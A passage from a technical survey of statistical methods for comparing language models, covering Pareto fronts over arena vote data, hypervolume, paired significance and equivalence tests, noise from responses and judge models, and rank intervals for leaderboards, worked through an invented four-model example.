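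Suppose the scores in the four-model example were all pass rates, and the same procedure ran with a 5% error tolerance and happened to estimate them exactly. It would accept A in phase four, after 4,936 observations per component, and D in phase five, after 20,656. It could not resolve B and C until phase eight, after about 1.45 million observations of each model per component. These figures are conservative because the guarantee covers every model, component and phase at once. Still, nearly all of the observations are needed to confirm that B dominates C.

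### How the number of votes scales

For $n$ models, $d$ components, a smallest gap of $\Delta$ and an error tolerance of $\alpha$, Shan and colleagues prove that the number of votes needed in the worst case grows roughly as

$$\frac{dn}{\Delta^2}\log\frac{1}{\alpha}.$$

The gap here is measured in hidden scores, and the formula leaves out smaller logarithmic factors. The paper also proves that no method with the same guarantee can avoid this growth in the worst case.

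Their simulations agree with the formula. Doubling the number of models from 64 to 128 raised the average number of votes from 1.66 million to 3.51 million. Halving the gap from 1.0 to 0.5 roughly quadrupled the average, from 4.46 million to 18.4 million. Requiring greater confidence had a smaller effect, since reducing the error tolerance from 20% to 0.1% took only 43% more votes.

Eliminating models early helps more when some are much easier to rule out than others. In those simulations, all the dominated models were equally hard to rule out, so sampling every model equally did about as well. On votes from the main Arena, which mix easy and hard cases, equal sampling with the same win-rate estimates needed 16.5 times as many draws as early elimination.

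### Three fronts from arena data

Shan and colleagues applied the method to three public collections of votes. Arena covers general text prompts, Search Arena covers models that search the web, and VisionArena covers questions about images. The last column below comes from the recurrence.

| Data | Models | Components | On the strict front | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena | 35 | 5 | 3 | 21.5 |
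| Search Arena | 8 | 9 | 5 | 7.9 |
| VisionArena | 12 | 8 | 3 | 11.6 |

The Arena front consists of Gemini 2.5 Pro, a March 2025 version of ChatGPT-4o and a preview of Grok 3. The VisionArena front consists of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and an experimental Gemini 1.5 Pro. Four of the five models on the Search Arena front are from the Sonar family, and the fifth is a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro with search.

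All three fronts are smaller than they would be if the scores were independent, and two are far smaller. The scores must therefore be positively correlated, which means that people tend to prefer the same models for code, mathematics and writing. This agrees with FinTrace, where the same models did well on most metrics and the weights made little difference to the ranking.

But a small front doesn't show that the best models have similar strengths. In one of Shan and colleagues' simulations, 16 strong models beat 48 weak ones on all ten components, and the scores within each group were independent. The front contained 15.7 of the 64 models on average, nearly the whole strong group. So a table with many weak models can have a small front even if the choice among the strong ones depends entirely on the weights.

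Part of the correlation between components on VisionArena arises because one vote can count towards several categories, such as homework and reading text in an image. The 23,458 records come from only 12,937 votes. Components that share votes are more correlated than they would be with separate votes. Arena and Search Arena assign each vote to a single category, so shared votes don't affect their fronts.

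The choice of components also matters, even when their number stays the same. When the components are general prompts, code and mathematics, Gemini 2.5 Pro is the only model on the Arena front. Replacing general prompts with instruction-following puts ChatGPT-4o and Grok 3 back on the front.

### The reference front came from the same votes

In all 100 trials on each dataset, the method found the same front that Shan and colleagues had calculated from the full collection of votes. Each trial drew its votes from that collection, with repetition. The Arena trials averaged 86.8 million draws from 73,135 records, or more than a thousand draws per record. The trials therefore show that the method can recover the front of a fixed dataset, but not that a new set of users would produce the same front.

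Shan and colleagues prove that the two fronts match if every measured win rate is off by less than half the smallest true gap. The smallest gap they measured on Arena is 0.0044, so the errors would have to stay below about 0.002. With an average of 836 votes per model and component, a win rate near one half has a standard error of about 0.017. The data are therefore too imprecise to guarantee that the front is right, though it could be, since the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

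The treatment of ties is a more direct reason for doubt. The main analysis leaves out votes for "tie" and "both bad", which make up 27.5% of the records on Arena. When Shan and colleagues counted these votes as half a win for each side, MiniMax-M1 joined the Arena front. When they used a statistical model of ties instead, MiniMax-M1 joined and ChatGPT-4o dropped out. Counting ties as half-wins barely changed the rankings (the correlation was at least 0.993 on every component), so very small shifts can change which models are on the front. The other two fronts stayed the same under both treatments.

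The fronts also cover only some of the models. To compare every pair on every component, Shan and colleagues kept 35 of 52 candidates on Arena, 8 of 13 on Search Arena and 12 of 17 on VisionArena. A model they left out might belong on a front or dominate a model now on it.

### Distance to the front

The margins from the elimination step also give a distance to the front. For model $X$, it is the largest margin by which any other model beats it:

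$$\Delta(X) = \max_{Y \ne X} \delta(Y, X).$$

For a strictly dominated model, this maximum is how much all its scores would have to rise before no other model beat it on every component. Shan and colleagues prove that a model on the front always attains the maximum, so the evaluator only has to compare a rejected model with those on the front.

For a model on the front, $\Delta$ is zero or negative, and its size shows how far all the model's scores could fall before another model matched or exceeded it on every component. This margin is 0.21 for D, 0.16 for A and 0.04 for B. It measures how secure a model's place on the front is, not how good the model is. B's margin is the smallest because C has similar scores, and removing C would raise it to 0.14 without changing B.

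### Hypervolume and its reference point

Hypervolume measures how much of the space of possible scores a set of models covers. Each model defines a box between its score vector and a fixed reference point that is worse on every component. The hypervolume is the volume of all the boxes together, counting overlaps once. A dominated model adds no volume, because its box lies inside the box of the model that dominates it.

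For one model and a reference point of zero, hypervolume is the product of the scores. People mostly use it to compare whole sets of points. Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, train a language model to follow a requested trade-off, such as 80% harmless and 20% helpful. Varying the request gives a series of points for each training method, and hypervolume summarizes each series as one number. For harmlessness and helpfulness on the BeaverTails dataset, their method, MAESTRO, reached 10.59 and the next best, Bone Soups, reached 9.48.

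You can interpret these hypervolumes only if you know the reference point. Lee and colleagues set it by taking the worst score on each component among all the methods and settings, then subtracting 10% of the range. Adding another poor method to the comparison can therefore change every method's hypervolume.

In the four-model example, this can affect which model looks most valuable. The table gives the volume that each front model covers but the other two don't. The second row uses Lee and colleagues' rule without model E, and the third uses it with model E included.

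| Reference point | A | B | D | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero on every component | 0.106 | 0.050 | 0.078 | A |
| Worst scores less 10% of range, without E | 0.0036 | 0.0067 | 0.0002 | B |
| Worst scores less 10% of range, with E | 0.013 | 0.049 | 0.073 | D |

Without E, D has the worst correctness and instruction-following in the table, so the reference point is just below D on both and D's box is very thin. Adding E lowers the reference point on both components and gives D the largest share, even though all four original models dominate E. An evaluator who reports hypervolume should fix the reference point in advance, preferably at the lowest useful score on each component, and publish it.

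Small differences in hypervolume can also fall within the variation between runs. On a summarisation task, Lee and colleagues report the highest hypervolume for MAESTRO, at 1.478 against 1.470 for Bone Soups, but MAESTRO's result had a standard deviation of 0.111 over five runs. A lead this small doesn't establish that MAESTRO is better. On the same task, it came third on the average score under the requested weights.

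### Sixth on every dataset and first overall

*Lost in Aggregation* (Tschalzev, Lüdtke and colleagues, 2026) examines what common averages reward, using results from TabArena. This benchmark compares 27 models that make predictions from tables of data. It has 51 datasets, each of which can be treated as a component. Its main score is Elo, a rating based on how often a model beats each of the others.

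An imaginary model that ranked sixth on every dataset came first overall under both Elo and average rank, because no real model is consistently near the top. A model that alternates between first and fourteenth place, for example, has an average rank of 7.5, which is worse than a constant sixth. A second imaginary model ranked either first or last on each dataset. Even when it was first on more than half of them, it missed the top ten under four of the five main metrics.

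Tschalzev and colleagues reveal such strengths by finding the best model on each dataset and testing whether it is significantly better than each of the others. A model is "irreplaceable" on a dataset if it is significantly better than all the rest. If several models are not significantly different from the best, all of them are "sufficient". A model is "fallible" if it is significantly worse than the median model, and "redundant" if it is significantly worse than the best model but not significantly worse than the median.

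Nine of the 27 models were irreplaceable on at least one dataset. RealMLP, which led the benchmark when it first appeared, was not one of them. It rarely did badly, but it matched the best model on only two datasets. CatBoost fell behind on many datasets but was the only model to reach the best performance on some.

This front differs from the Pareto front. The model that always ranks sixth never has the best score, but it is on the Pareto front unless one model beats it on all 51 datasets. B is in a similar position in the four-model example. It would look unnecessary if we counted only the best scores, because A leads on correctness and instruction-following and D leads on safety.

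Whether B is unnecessary depends on what the components are. Someone with 51 datasets can use a different model for each, so they benefit from a model that is best on a few of them but not from one that consistently ranks sixth. But correctness and safety are properties of the same response, so a user can't combine A's correctness with D's safety. B may then be the best choice even though it doesn't lead on any component. Tschalzev and colleagues recommend the usual averages for choosing a reliable default model and offer their categories as a supplement to them.

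Their categories also depend on which models are in the table. Adding a near-copy of an "irreplaceable" model would make both models "sufficient", even though the original is as good as before. They acknowledge that a test may find no significant difference because it has too little data. Noisy datasets will therefore tend to have more "sufficient" models.

### What the front leaves open

A single high score can keep a poor model on the front. Model G, from the comparison of floors and strict priority, is there only because it has the highest safety score. The distance measure shows how narrowly G qualifies, since it would lose its place if its scores fell by slightly more than its 0.002 lead over D. A floor on correctness would remove G altogether.

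The front also doesn't rank its members, so an evaluator who needs one model still has to set floors, compare minimum scores or weight the components, although some models on the front won't come first under any weights. With many components, nearly every model may be on the front, so finding it rules out very few. Combining components before finding the front can help if they really measure the same ability.

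A model on the front can also be unbalanced. A is on it, with the least balanced scores of the original four. Someone who needs a model without serious weaknesses would also need to check each front member's lowest score.

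## Deciding whether two close averages differ

In the four-model example, A's mean is 0.7333 and B's is 0.7300. A's lead of 0.0033 matters only if A would probably still lead on a different set of prompts.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends using methods long established in other sciences to check whether two language models' averages differ. Miller treats the prompts as a random sample from a much larger set that the evaluator could have used, and estimates how much the result would change with a different sample. Later work has measured the noise in real evaluations, found where the method fails on small ones, and added a separate statistical test for showing that two models are equally good.

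### The test step by step

The evaluator starts by subtracting B's score from A's on every prompt. If $r_{ik}(X)$ is model $X$'s score on prompt $i$ and component $k$, and the $K$ components have equal weights, the difference on prompt $i$ is

$$d_i = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left[r_{ik}(A) - r_{ik}(B)\right].$$

The average of these differences, $\bar d$, is the gap between the two means. Its standard error measures how much the gap typically varies from one sample of $n$ prompts to another:

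$$\text{SE} = \frac{\sigma_d}{\sqrt{n}}, \qquad \sigma_d = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(d_i - \bar d)^2}.$$

Suppose the standard deviation $\sigma_d$ is 0.25 for A and B. The standard error on 500 prompts is then 0.25/√500, or about 0.011.

This formula assumes that the prompts are independent. Many tests break that assumption, for example by asking several questions about one passage or translating one question into several languages. A model that misreads the passage may get all of its questions wrong, so ten questions about it provide less information than ten unrelated ones. The remedy is to add up the deviations within each group of related prompts, or cluster, before squaring them:

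$$\text{SE}_{\text{cluster}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{c}\Big(\sum_{i \in c}(d_i - \bar d)\Big)^2}.$$

The correction can be large. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found that clustering raised the standard error of one model's score from 0.44 to 1.34 points. If the 500 prompts in the example were 100 requests, each worded five ways, and the differences for wordings of the same request had a correlation of 0.5, the standard error would rise from 0.011 to 0.019. The rest of the example assumes independent prompts.

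The 95% confidence interval is the gap plus or minus 1.96 standard errors:

$$\bar d \pm 1.96 \times \text{SE} = 0.0033 \pm 0.022.$$

It runs from −0.019 to 0.025. Since it includes zero, the data don't establish which model has the higher mean.

The minimum detectable difference is the smallest true gap that a test of this size would find with a stated probability, here 80%:

$$\delta_{\min} = (1.96 + 0.84) \times \text{SE} \approx 0.031.$$

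The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the 80% chance of success. An evaluator who has a rough value for $\sigma_d$ from earlier tests can calculate this before running anything. Solving for $n$ gives the number of prompts needed to find a gap of size $\delta$:

$$n = \left(\frac{2.80\,\sigma_d}{\delta}\right)^2.$$

For a gap of 0.0033, this is about 44,000 prompts, 88 times as many as the example has.

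A significant result from a test this small can also be misleading. If A's true lead is 0.0033, the measured gap will be significant only about 6% of the time. A gap must exceed 0.022 to be significant, so any significant gap will be at least six times the size of the true lead. In about a fifth of those cases, B will appear to lead.

### The same test on each component

The mean leaves out most of the information the 500 prompts provide about A and B. The table shows the results of the same test on each component, again with invented standard deviations.

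| Score | A's lead | Standard deviation | 95% interval | Minimum detectable difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.0033 | 0.25 | −0.019 to 0.025 | 0.031 |
| Correctness | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.138 to 0.182 | 0.031 |
| Instruction-following | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.128 to 0.172 | 0.031 |
| Safety | −0.30 | 0.60 | −0.353 to −0.247 | 0.075 |

Two models can tie on the average and still differ clearly on a component. A and B differ clearly on all three, and their averages are close only because A's leads on two components nearly cancel B's lead on the third. Even on safety, the noisiest component, the gap of 0.30 is more than 11 standard errors. Testing three components raises the chance of a false alarm, which would matter for borderline results but not for gaps this large.

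Running 44,000 prompts would therefore be a poor use of money. It might confirm that A's mean is slightly higher, but a small change in the weights would reverse that order. The results from the 500 prompts already show the trade-off between the two models.

Counting how many components each model wins can mislead without a test of each difference, because some leads may be due to chance. In an example invented by Miller, the model Dreadnought beats Galleon by 3.1 points on coding and 2.7 on multilingual arithmetic, while Galleon wins by 2.5 points on mathematics. Galleon's lead is the smallest, but it is the only one the data support. Its interval is 1.2 to 3.8 points, while both of Dreadnought's leads have intervals that include zero. The mathematics test has 5,000 questions and the coding test has 164, which helps explain why the smaller lead is better supported.

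### Why pairing helps

An evaluator could ignore the pairing and combine the separate standard errors of the two models. This is the only option when two developers publish scores from different samples of questions. When both models answer the same prompts, it wastes information, because a hard prompt tends to lower both scores and leaves the difference unchanged. If the models' scores have a correlation of $\rho$ across prompts,

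$$\text{SE}_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{\text{SE}_A^2 + \text{SE}_B^2 - 2\rho\,\text{SE}_A\,\text{SE}_B}.$$

With equal standard errors and a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the variance, so half as many prompts give the same precision. (Miller puts the reduction at a third for this case, which is an arithmetic slip. It carries over to an example that asks for 969 questions to detect a gap of 3 points, where the stated assumptions require about 727.)

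With pass-or-fail scores, each difference is 1, 0 or −1, and only the prompts where the models disagree help show which is better. If they disagree on a share $p_d$ of the prompts, the variance of the difference is $p_d - \bar d^{\,2}$. The safety standard deviation of 0.60 means the models disagree on about 226 of the 500 prompts, with only B safe on 188 and only A safe on 38.

*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) compares neighbouring models in the top ten on MMLU-Pro, a test with 12,032 questions. The second and third models are 1.73 points apart, and the fifth and sixth are 1.88 points apart. Detecting the first gap takes 778 questions, but detecting the second takes 5,787, because the second and third models are closely related and disagree on only 360 questions, while the fifth and sixth disagree on 3,134.

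On a separate set of 40 comparisons, the paired calculation typically required fewer than half as many questions as the unpaired one. Kotawala attributes the unpaired formula to Miller, but Miller's sample-size formula assumes pairing.

Some sample-size calculators return the number of prompts per model for an unpaired test. A user may multiply that number by $1 - \rho$ to adjust for pairing, which gives about half the prompts the test needs. For accuracies of 65% and 60% with a correlation of 0.3, this gives 515 prompts instead of 1,028. Kotawala reproduced the error with three of five common formulas and tools, but did not check how often it occurs in published evaluations.

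### When a test is too small for the formula

The interval above relies on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent scores is approximately normally distributed. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) accept this approach for tests with thousands of examples, but find that it usually gives error bars that are far too narrow on small, specialised tests. For those, they recommend other methods, including Bayesian ones.

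Suppose two models take a pass-or-fail test of 50 prompts and disagree on five, all in favour of the first. The gap between their averages is 0.10, and the formula gives an interval of 0.016 to 0.184, which excludes zero. But if the models were equally good, each disagreement would be like a coin toss, and all five would favour the same model with probability 2 × (1/2)⁵, or 6.25%. By this exact calculation, the difference is not significant at the usual 5% level. The formula is unreliable here because the models disagree on only five prompts.

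For pass-or-fail scores, the number of disagreements is therefore a better guide than the number of prompts. Two nearly identical models might disagree on only a handful of 1,000 prompts. An exact test takes no extra work, and in Kotawala's simulations with 500 prompts, exact and approximate tests both had false-alarm rates within about one percentage point of 5%.

The choice of test can still decide a borderline case. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning with 10,042 questions, Gemma-7B leads Llama-3-8B by 0.46 points. Only one of the models is right on 544 questions, Gemma-7B on 295 and Llama-3-8B on 249. The approximate test gives a p-value (the chance of a gap at least this large if the models were equally good) of 0.049, and the exact test gives 0.054. These values fall on either side of the usual 0.05 threshold, but they are too close to justify calling one result significant and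 the other not.

### Published gaps that a test cannot resolve

Kotawala calls a gap between two models unresolved if the test has too few questions to detect a true gap of that size 80% of the time. By this standard, 11 of the 40 gaps were unresolved when every pair among five open models was compared on four tests from Open LLM Leaderboard v1. All seven gaps of 2 points or less were unresolved, as were four of the ten between 2 and 5 points. Every larger gap was resolved. In the MMLU-Pro top ten, four of the nine gaps between neighbouring models were unresolved, even with 12,032 questions.

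The label "unresolved" applies when the measured gap is less than 2.80 standard errors. Significance at the 5% level requires only 1.96, so an unresolved gap can still be significant. For example, the eighth and ninth models on MMLU-Pro are 0.86 points apart with a p-value of about 0.007, which is fairly strong evidence that the eighth is better. They count as unresolved because reliably detecting a gap that small would take 13,086 questions. Only three of the nine pairs fail an ordinary significance test.

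Kotawala acknowledges that the label adds no information about a single pair beyond the p-value. It is more useful for planning the next test than for deciding whether to believe an existing result, for which the confidence interval is easier to interpret.

Clustering changes the MMLU-Pro results more than the choice of label does. When Kotawala treated the 14 subjects as clusters, the number of unresolved pairs rose from four to six. The fourth model leads the fifth by 6.61 points, and resolving that difference seemed to require only 433 questions. Because the lead is concentrated in certain subjects, accounting for clustering raised the requirement to 13,621.

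Whether clustering by subject is the right correction depends on what the score is for. It treats the 14 subjects as a sample from many possible ones, which suits someone who wants to know how the models would do on other subjects but is unnecessary for someone who cares only about these 14. The result also depends on how the questions are grouped. Grouping them by difficulty left all nine pairs unresolved, while splitting each subject in two left five unresolved.

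### Noise from the responses

A model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so some of the noise in a gap comes from the responses. Sida Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls this prediction noise, and calls the effect of having sampled these questions and not others data noise. The two variances add up:

$$\text{Var}(d) = \underbrace{\text{Var}_x\big(\mathbb{E}[d \mid x]\big)}_{\text{data noise}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_x\big[\text{Var}(d \mid x)\big]}_{\text{prediction noise}},$$

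where $x$ is the question. The distinction matters because an evaluator can reduce prediction noise by collecting several responses to each prompt and averaging their scores. Data noise falls only with more questions.

Across many tests and pairs of models, Wang found that prediction noise, the chance variation in each model's answers, is usually the larger part of the noise in a paired comparison. Pairing removes much of the data noise, because models of similar ability tend to find the same questions hard, but it can't remove prediction noise. Averaging several answers to each question reduces prediction noise, so the two methods work best together. On HumanEval, a coding test with 164 problems, an unpaired gap between single answers has to reach 11 points to be significant for models that solve about half the problems. Pairing or averaging alone lowers this threshold to 8 points, and doing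 both lowers it to between 2 and 4.

Even if two thirds of the variance were prediction noise and averaging removed all of it, comparing A and B would still require about 14,700 prompts.

Miller advises against removing prediction noise by setting the model's temperature to zero, so that it nearly always gives its most likely answer, because this changes the model under test and can increase data noise. For example, if a model is 60% likely to answer one true-or-false question correctly and 40% likely to answer another correctly, at temperature zero it will get the first right every time and the second wrong every time.

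Running the whole test several times and reporting the spread of the totals captures prediction noise but not data noise, because every run uses the same questions. A model that always gave the same answers would have a spread of zero, even on a test of 20 questions.

When a table gives only accuracies, Wang suggests approximating the standard error of the gap between two models by that of a single model's score, $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$ for accuracy $p$ on $n$ questions, because the two are often close. In the MMLU-Pro data, this rule gives 0.44 points for the fifth and sixth models, and the paired calculation gives 0.47. For the top two, which are versions of the same model, the rule gives 0.40, but the correct figure is 0.16. The rule is reasonable for unrelated models but can hide real differences between closely related ones. Wang's measurements come only from tests of correctness and don't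 correct for clusters, so the rule may not carry over to safety scores or judges' ratings.

### Running the judge again

A judge model adds its own noise. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) reports an experiment that collected one answer per prompt from each of ten models and had the same judge score those answers ten times at temperature zero. On Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2, the judge compares each answer with one from a fixed baseline model. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, two runs disagreed on about 5% of verdicts on both tests.

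This noise mostly averaged out over hundreds of prompts. No model's overall win or loss against the baseline flipped in any run, and the sets of the top one, three and five models stayed the same. But Llama-4-Maverick and Llama-3.3-70B swapped places in 4 of the 10 runs on AlpacaEval 2.

If two runs of the judge disagree on 5.3% of win-or-loss verdicts, the average variance of a verdict is half of that, 0.026. Over 805 prompts, the judge alone gives each model's win rate a standard deviation of about 0.6 points, and the gap between two models a standard deviation of about 0.8 points. The two Llama models had win rates of 39.6% and 39.3%, a gap of 0.3 points, so by this rough calculation their order should reverse in a little over a third of runs.

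Other judges changed their verdicts between runs at different rates. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed only 0.13% on Arena-Hard, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed 5.2% there and 9.7% on AlpacaEval 2. With Sonnet 4.5 as the judge, the top three on Arena-Hard differed in at least half of all pairs of runs. These rates may be too low, because Ayyagari did not prevent the cloud service from reusing stored verdicts. If the service reused them more often for one judge than for another, that would also distort the comparison between judges.

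The choice of prompts mattered more than the judge's inconsistency. With Gemini as the judge on Arena-Hard, Ayyagari estimated that six of the nine neighbouring pairs were too close to separate when counting both sources of noise. The estimate was also six with prompt sampling alone, but three with judge noise alone. Each model gave only one answer per prompt, so the estimate for prompt sampling also includes chance variation in those answers. The result therefore doesn't necessarily contradict Wang's finding that prediction noise is usually larger than data noise.

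Ayyagari recommends at least five judge runs for any published score. On a fixed budget, new prompts or fresh responses would probably reduce the uncertainty more than repeated judge runs, since the judge adds little to it. Repeating runs is more useful when the set of prompts can't grow, or when nobody knows how consistent the judge is.

Repeating an evaluation won't reveal a bias that the judge has in every run. On Arena-Hard, Gemini 2.5 Pro as a judge ranked its own answers above those of Qwen3-235B, while all three Claude judges ranked Gemini's answers below Qwen's. Gemini may favour its own answers, or the judges may differ in how they treat answers cut off by the length limit. About 13% of the answers on Arena-Hard were cut off. The standard error doesn't account for either possibility, so a close result needs a second judge from another developer.

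### Showing that two models are equivalent

The test found no difference between the means of A and B, but they may still differ, because the interval allows a lead of 0.025 for A or 0.019 for B. A smaller test would have been even less likely to find a difference.

An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. The evaluator fixes an indifference margin $m$ in advance, a gap below which the two models count as equally good in practice. The starting assumption is that the true gap is at least $m$ in one direction or the other. Two one-sided tests then try to rule out each direction, and the models count as equivalent only if both succeed. With each test at the 5% level, this amounts to checking whether the 90% interval lies entirely inside the margin:

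$$-m < \bar d - 1.645 \times \text{SE} \quad \text{and} \quad \bar d + 1.645 \times \text{SE} < m.$$

The 90% interval for the difference between A and B runs from −0.015 to 0.022. This is enough to show that their means are equivalent within a margin of 0.03, but not within 0.02. At the 0.02 margin, the evaluator can't claim a difference or equivalence, because 500 prompts were too few to decide. Even if the two true means were identical, a test of this size would have had only an 11% chance of showing equivalence at that margin.

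Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, audited published claims that a compressed model, one stored with less precision to save memory, performs as well as the original. None of the 16 eligible claims had a margin, or acceptable difference in performance, set in advance. Item-by-item results for the tasks behind the claims were not released either, so readers cannot check whether the claims are true.

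Singh also gives a formula for the number of test items:

$$n = \left(\frac{(1.645 + 0.84)\,\sigma_d}{m}\right)^2.$$

On MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, a compressed model and its original typically disagree on 14% of questions, and the formula gives 2,164 questions for a margin of 2 points. Halving the margin quadruples the number. If the true gap is zero, each one-sided test has an 80% chance of succeeding, which Singh describes as 80% power. But both tests have to succeed, and the chance of that is about 60%. Replacing 0.84 with 1.28 in the formula raises the power to 80% and the requirement to about 3,000 questions. For A and B with a margin of 0.02, the corrected formula gives about 1,340 prompts. If the true gap isn't zero, the test needs more.

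Justifying the margin is the hard part. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) uses 3 points on a 100-point scale, because this is about a fifth of the scores' standard deviation and smaller than the usual disagreement between human raters. It also reports results for margins of 5 and 7 points. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, uses 0.05 on a 0-to-1 scale to test whether a model's temperature setting affects its scores. Its pooled translation results treat items as independent even though the same English sentences recur across languages, so the intervals may be too narrow.

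A wide margin makes equivalence easy to show. *NOLLI* (2026) compares models on English and Korean versions of the same kinds of puzzle, using a margin of 10 points taken from the tolerance of its difficulty levels. All 12 models it tested for equivalence passed. For four of them, a paired test also found a difference of up to 4.8 points between the languages. The two results are compatible because a real difference can be smaller than the margin. But 4.8 points would separate many models on a leaderboard, so a margin that suits puzzle difficulty could be far too wide for choosing a model.

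Models with equivalent averages can also behave differently. Singh compared two compressed versions of Qwen2.5-7B on 1,000 school mathematics problems and found accuracies 0.58 points apart. Yet 9.1% of the answers were correct only in the first version and 8.5% only in the second. Replacing one version with the other would barely change the score, but more than one answer in six would change between right and wrong.

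Models with equivalent means can also differ widely on individual components. At a margin of 0.03, A and B pass the equivalence test on the mean, although A's responses are safe 42% of the time and B's 72%. An evaluator who wants to call two models interchangeable should set a margin for each component and require the models to pass on all of them, whereas A and B would fail on every one.

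## Deciding whether a whole ranking means anything

A ranking of five models orders ten pairs. Some of those orderings may be well supported, while others are little better than chance. Rank intervals distinguish the two by showing the range of places each model could hold, given the uncertainty in the scores.

### Building a rank interval

The evaluator runs the paired test on every pair of models in both directions, which means 20 one-sided tests for five models. The rest is counting, as Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, explain. If the tests show that two models are better than $X$, then $X$ can't rank above third. With $M$ models and 1 as the top rank, the interval for $X$ runs from

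$$L(X) = 1 + \#\{\text{models shown to be better than } X\}$$

to

$$U(X) = M - \#\{\text{models shown to be worse than } X\}.$$

Running this many tests will produce false alarms unless the evaluator corrects for their number. Holm's correction sorts the $K$ p-values in a group of tests from smallest to largest. It compares the smallest with $\alpha/K$, the next with $\alpha/(K-1)$ and so on, and stops at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. For a 95% interval, each model has one group of tests for the models above it and another for the models below it, each with $\alpha = 0.025$.

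We rank A, B, C and D from the running example, together with the weak model E, by their means. We assume that the difference between any two models has a standard deviation of 0.25 across prompts, as it did for A and B. With 500 prompts, the p-values for A being better are almost 0 against E, 0.018 against C, 0.068 against D and 0.383 against B. The p-value for E is below 0.025/4, but the one for C is above 0.025/3, so the procedure stops there. Only E has been shown to be worse than A, and no model has been shown to be better, so the interval for A's rank runs from 1 to 4.

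| Model | Mean | Rank interval, 500 prompts | Rank interval, 2,500 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.733 | 1 to 4 | 1 to 2 |
| B | 0.730 | 1 to 4 | 1 to 2 |
| D | 0.717 | 1 to 4 | 3 to 4 |
| C | 0.710 | 1 to 4 | 3 to 4 |
| E | 0.207 | 5 | 5 |

Without the correction, A's lead over C would have counted as significant, and A's interval would have been 1 to 3. With five times as many prompts and the same means, the top four would split into two pairs.

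Each of these intervals has a 95% chance of containing its own model's true rank. That isn't enough for someone who chooses which model to make a claim about after seeing the ranking. Neuhof and Benjamini therefore treat all the tests as one group, which widens the intervals but gives a 95% chance that they are all right.

*Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) builds similar ranges from confidence intervals and leaves the order of two models unresolved if the interval for their difference contains zero.

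A simpler method is the bootstrap, which draws many new samples from the existing prompts, ranks the models on each, and reports the range of ranks each model received. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) publishes such ranges next to its scores. The method works badly when models are equally good. If two equal models happen to be two standard errors apart in the original sample, the new samples will be centred on that gap, and the same model will come first in nearly all of them. In simulations for *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (2026), also by Neuhof and Benjamini, bootstrap intervals that should have been right 95% of the time were right 98% of the time without ties but only 66% with them. Intervals from corrected pairwise tests were right at least 98% of the time in both cases.

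### One benchmark, three sets of intervals

The tests also depend on what counts as one observation. Neuhof and Benjamini show this with a dataset in which 15 models answered questions from 57 subjects in MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, with each question worded in 100 ways. They sampled 100 questions per subject, which gives 570,000 answers per model.

Treating every answer as a separate observation gave each model an interval containing a single rank. That result applies only to this set of questions and wordings, because 100 wordings of one question aren't 100 independent questions.

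Averaging each model's answers within each subject and treating the 57 subject scores as the observations left the gaps between the models' averages unchanged. But the intervals overlapped, and three different models could have ranked fourth. Averaging within each wording instead gave nearly the same clear ranking as using the individual answers. The models' relative performance varied much more between subjects than between wordings. The larger number of wordings didn't explain the clearer ranking, since a random 57 of them gave consistent results.

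Suppose the difference between two models' scores on each answer has a standard deviation of 0.5. Over 570,000 independent answers, the standard error of the average gap would be 0.07 points. If the gap varies between subjects with a standard deviation of 5 points, the standard error over 57 subjects would be 0.66 points, about ten times as large.

Another weakness of the single-answer ranking is that many models in the middle are so close that their differences, though statistically significant, hardly matter. When Neuhof and Benjamini required a lead to exceed an indifference margin of 2 points, the intervals overlapped in that analysis too.

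Many subjects barely separated the models. In 27 of the 57, at least 14 of the 15 models could have been in the top three. Neuhof and Benjamini tried leaving these subjects out and reserved part of the 5% error allowance for the selection. Dropping them makes the remaining differences easier to see, but the new ranking applies only to subjects on which the models differ.

### The same components or new ones

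A ranking can hold for the components in the table but fail for a different set of the same kind. If the components are 12 languages chosen from a hundred, someone who works in one of the others needs to know how much the ranking varies between languages, which they can't learn from more prompts in the same 12.

Such a test can establish almost nothing when there are few components. B beats C on all three components, by 0.04, 0.01 and 0.01. The average gap is 0.02 with a standard error of 0.01, but with only three observations the p-value is 0.18. For A and B, the 95% interval would extend about 0.65 on either side of the average gap.

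That test would be wrong for the running example, however. The evaluator chose correctness, instruction-following and safety because they matter, not as a random sample from a larger set of properties, so the components are fixed and only the prompts are a sample. A report should state whether its ranking applies only to the chosen components or also to the larger set they were drawn from, because the same scores can support a firm order in the first case and no order in the second.

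### Predicting a model's rank on a new task

A user with a new task may care more about where a model will probably rank on that task than about its average rank. In *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards*, Neuhof and Benjamini first build a rank interval for each model on each task. Then, for each model, they sort the upper and lower ends of these intervals separately and cut off the extremes.

On MMLU, they used 47 subjects to build the ranges and kept 10 for testing. Each of the 47 subjects gave a model a best and a worst possible rank. The model's range ran from the 12th of its best possible ranks to the 36th of its worst possible ranks, both counted from the top, so it roughly covered the middle half of the subjects. The method guarantees only a 45% chance that such a range contains the model's rank on a new subject. This guarantee is cautious. In simulations without ties or correlations between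 models, ranges with the same cut-offs contained the model's rank between 73% and 99% of the time on average. A stricter guarantee requires wider ranges. The guarantee assumes that new tasks come from the same source as the old ones.

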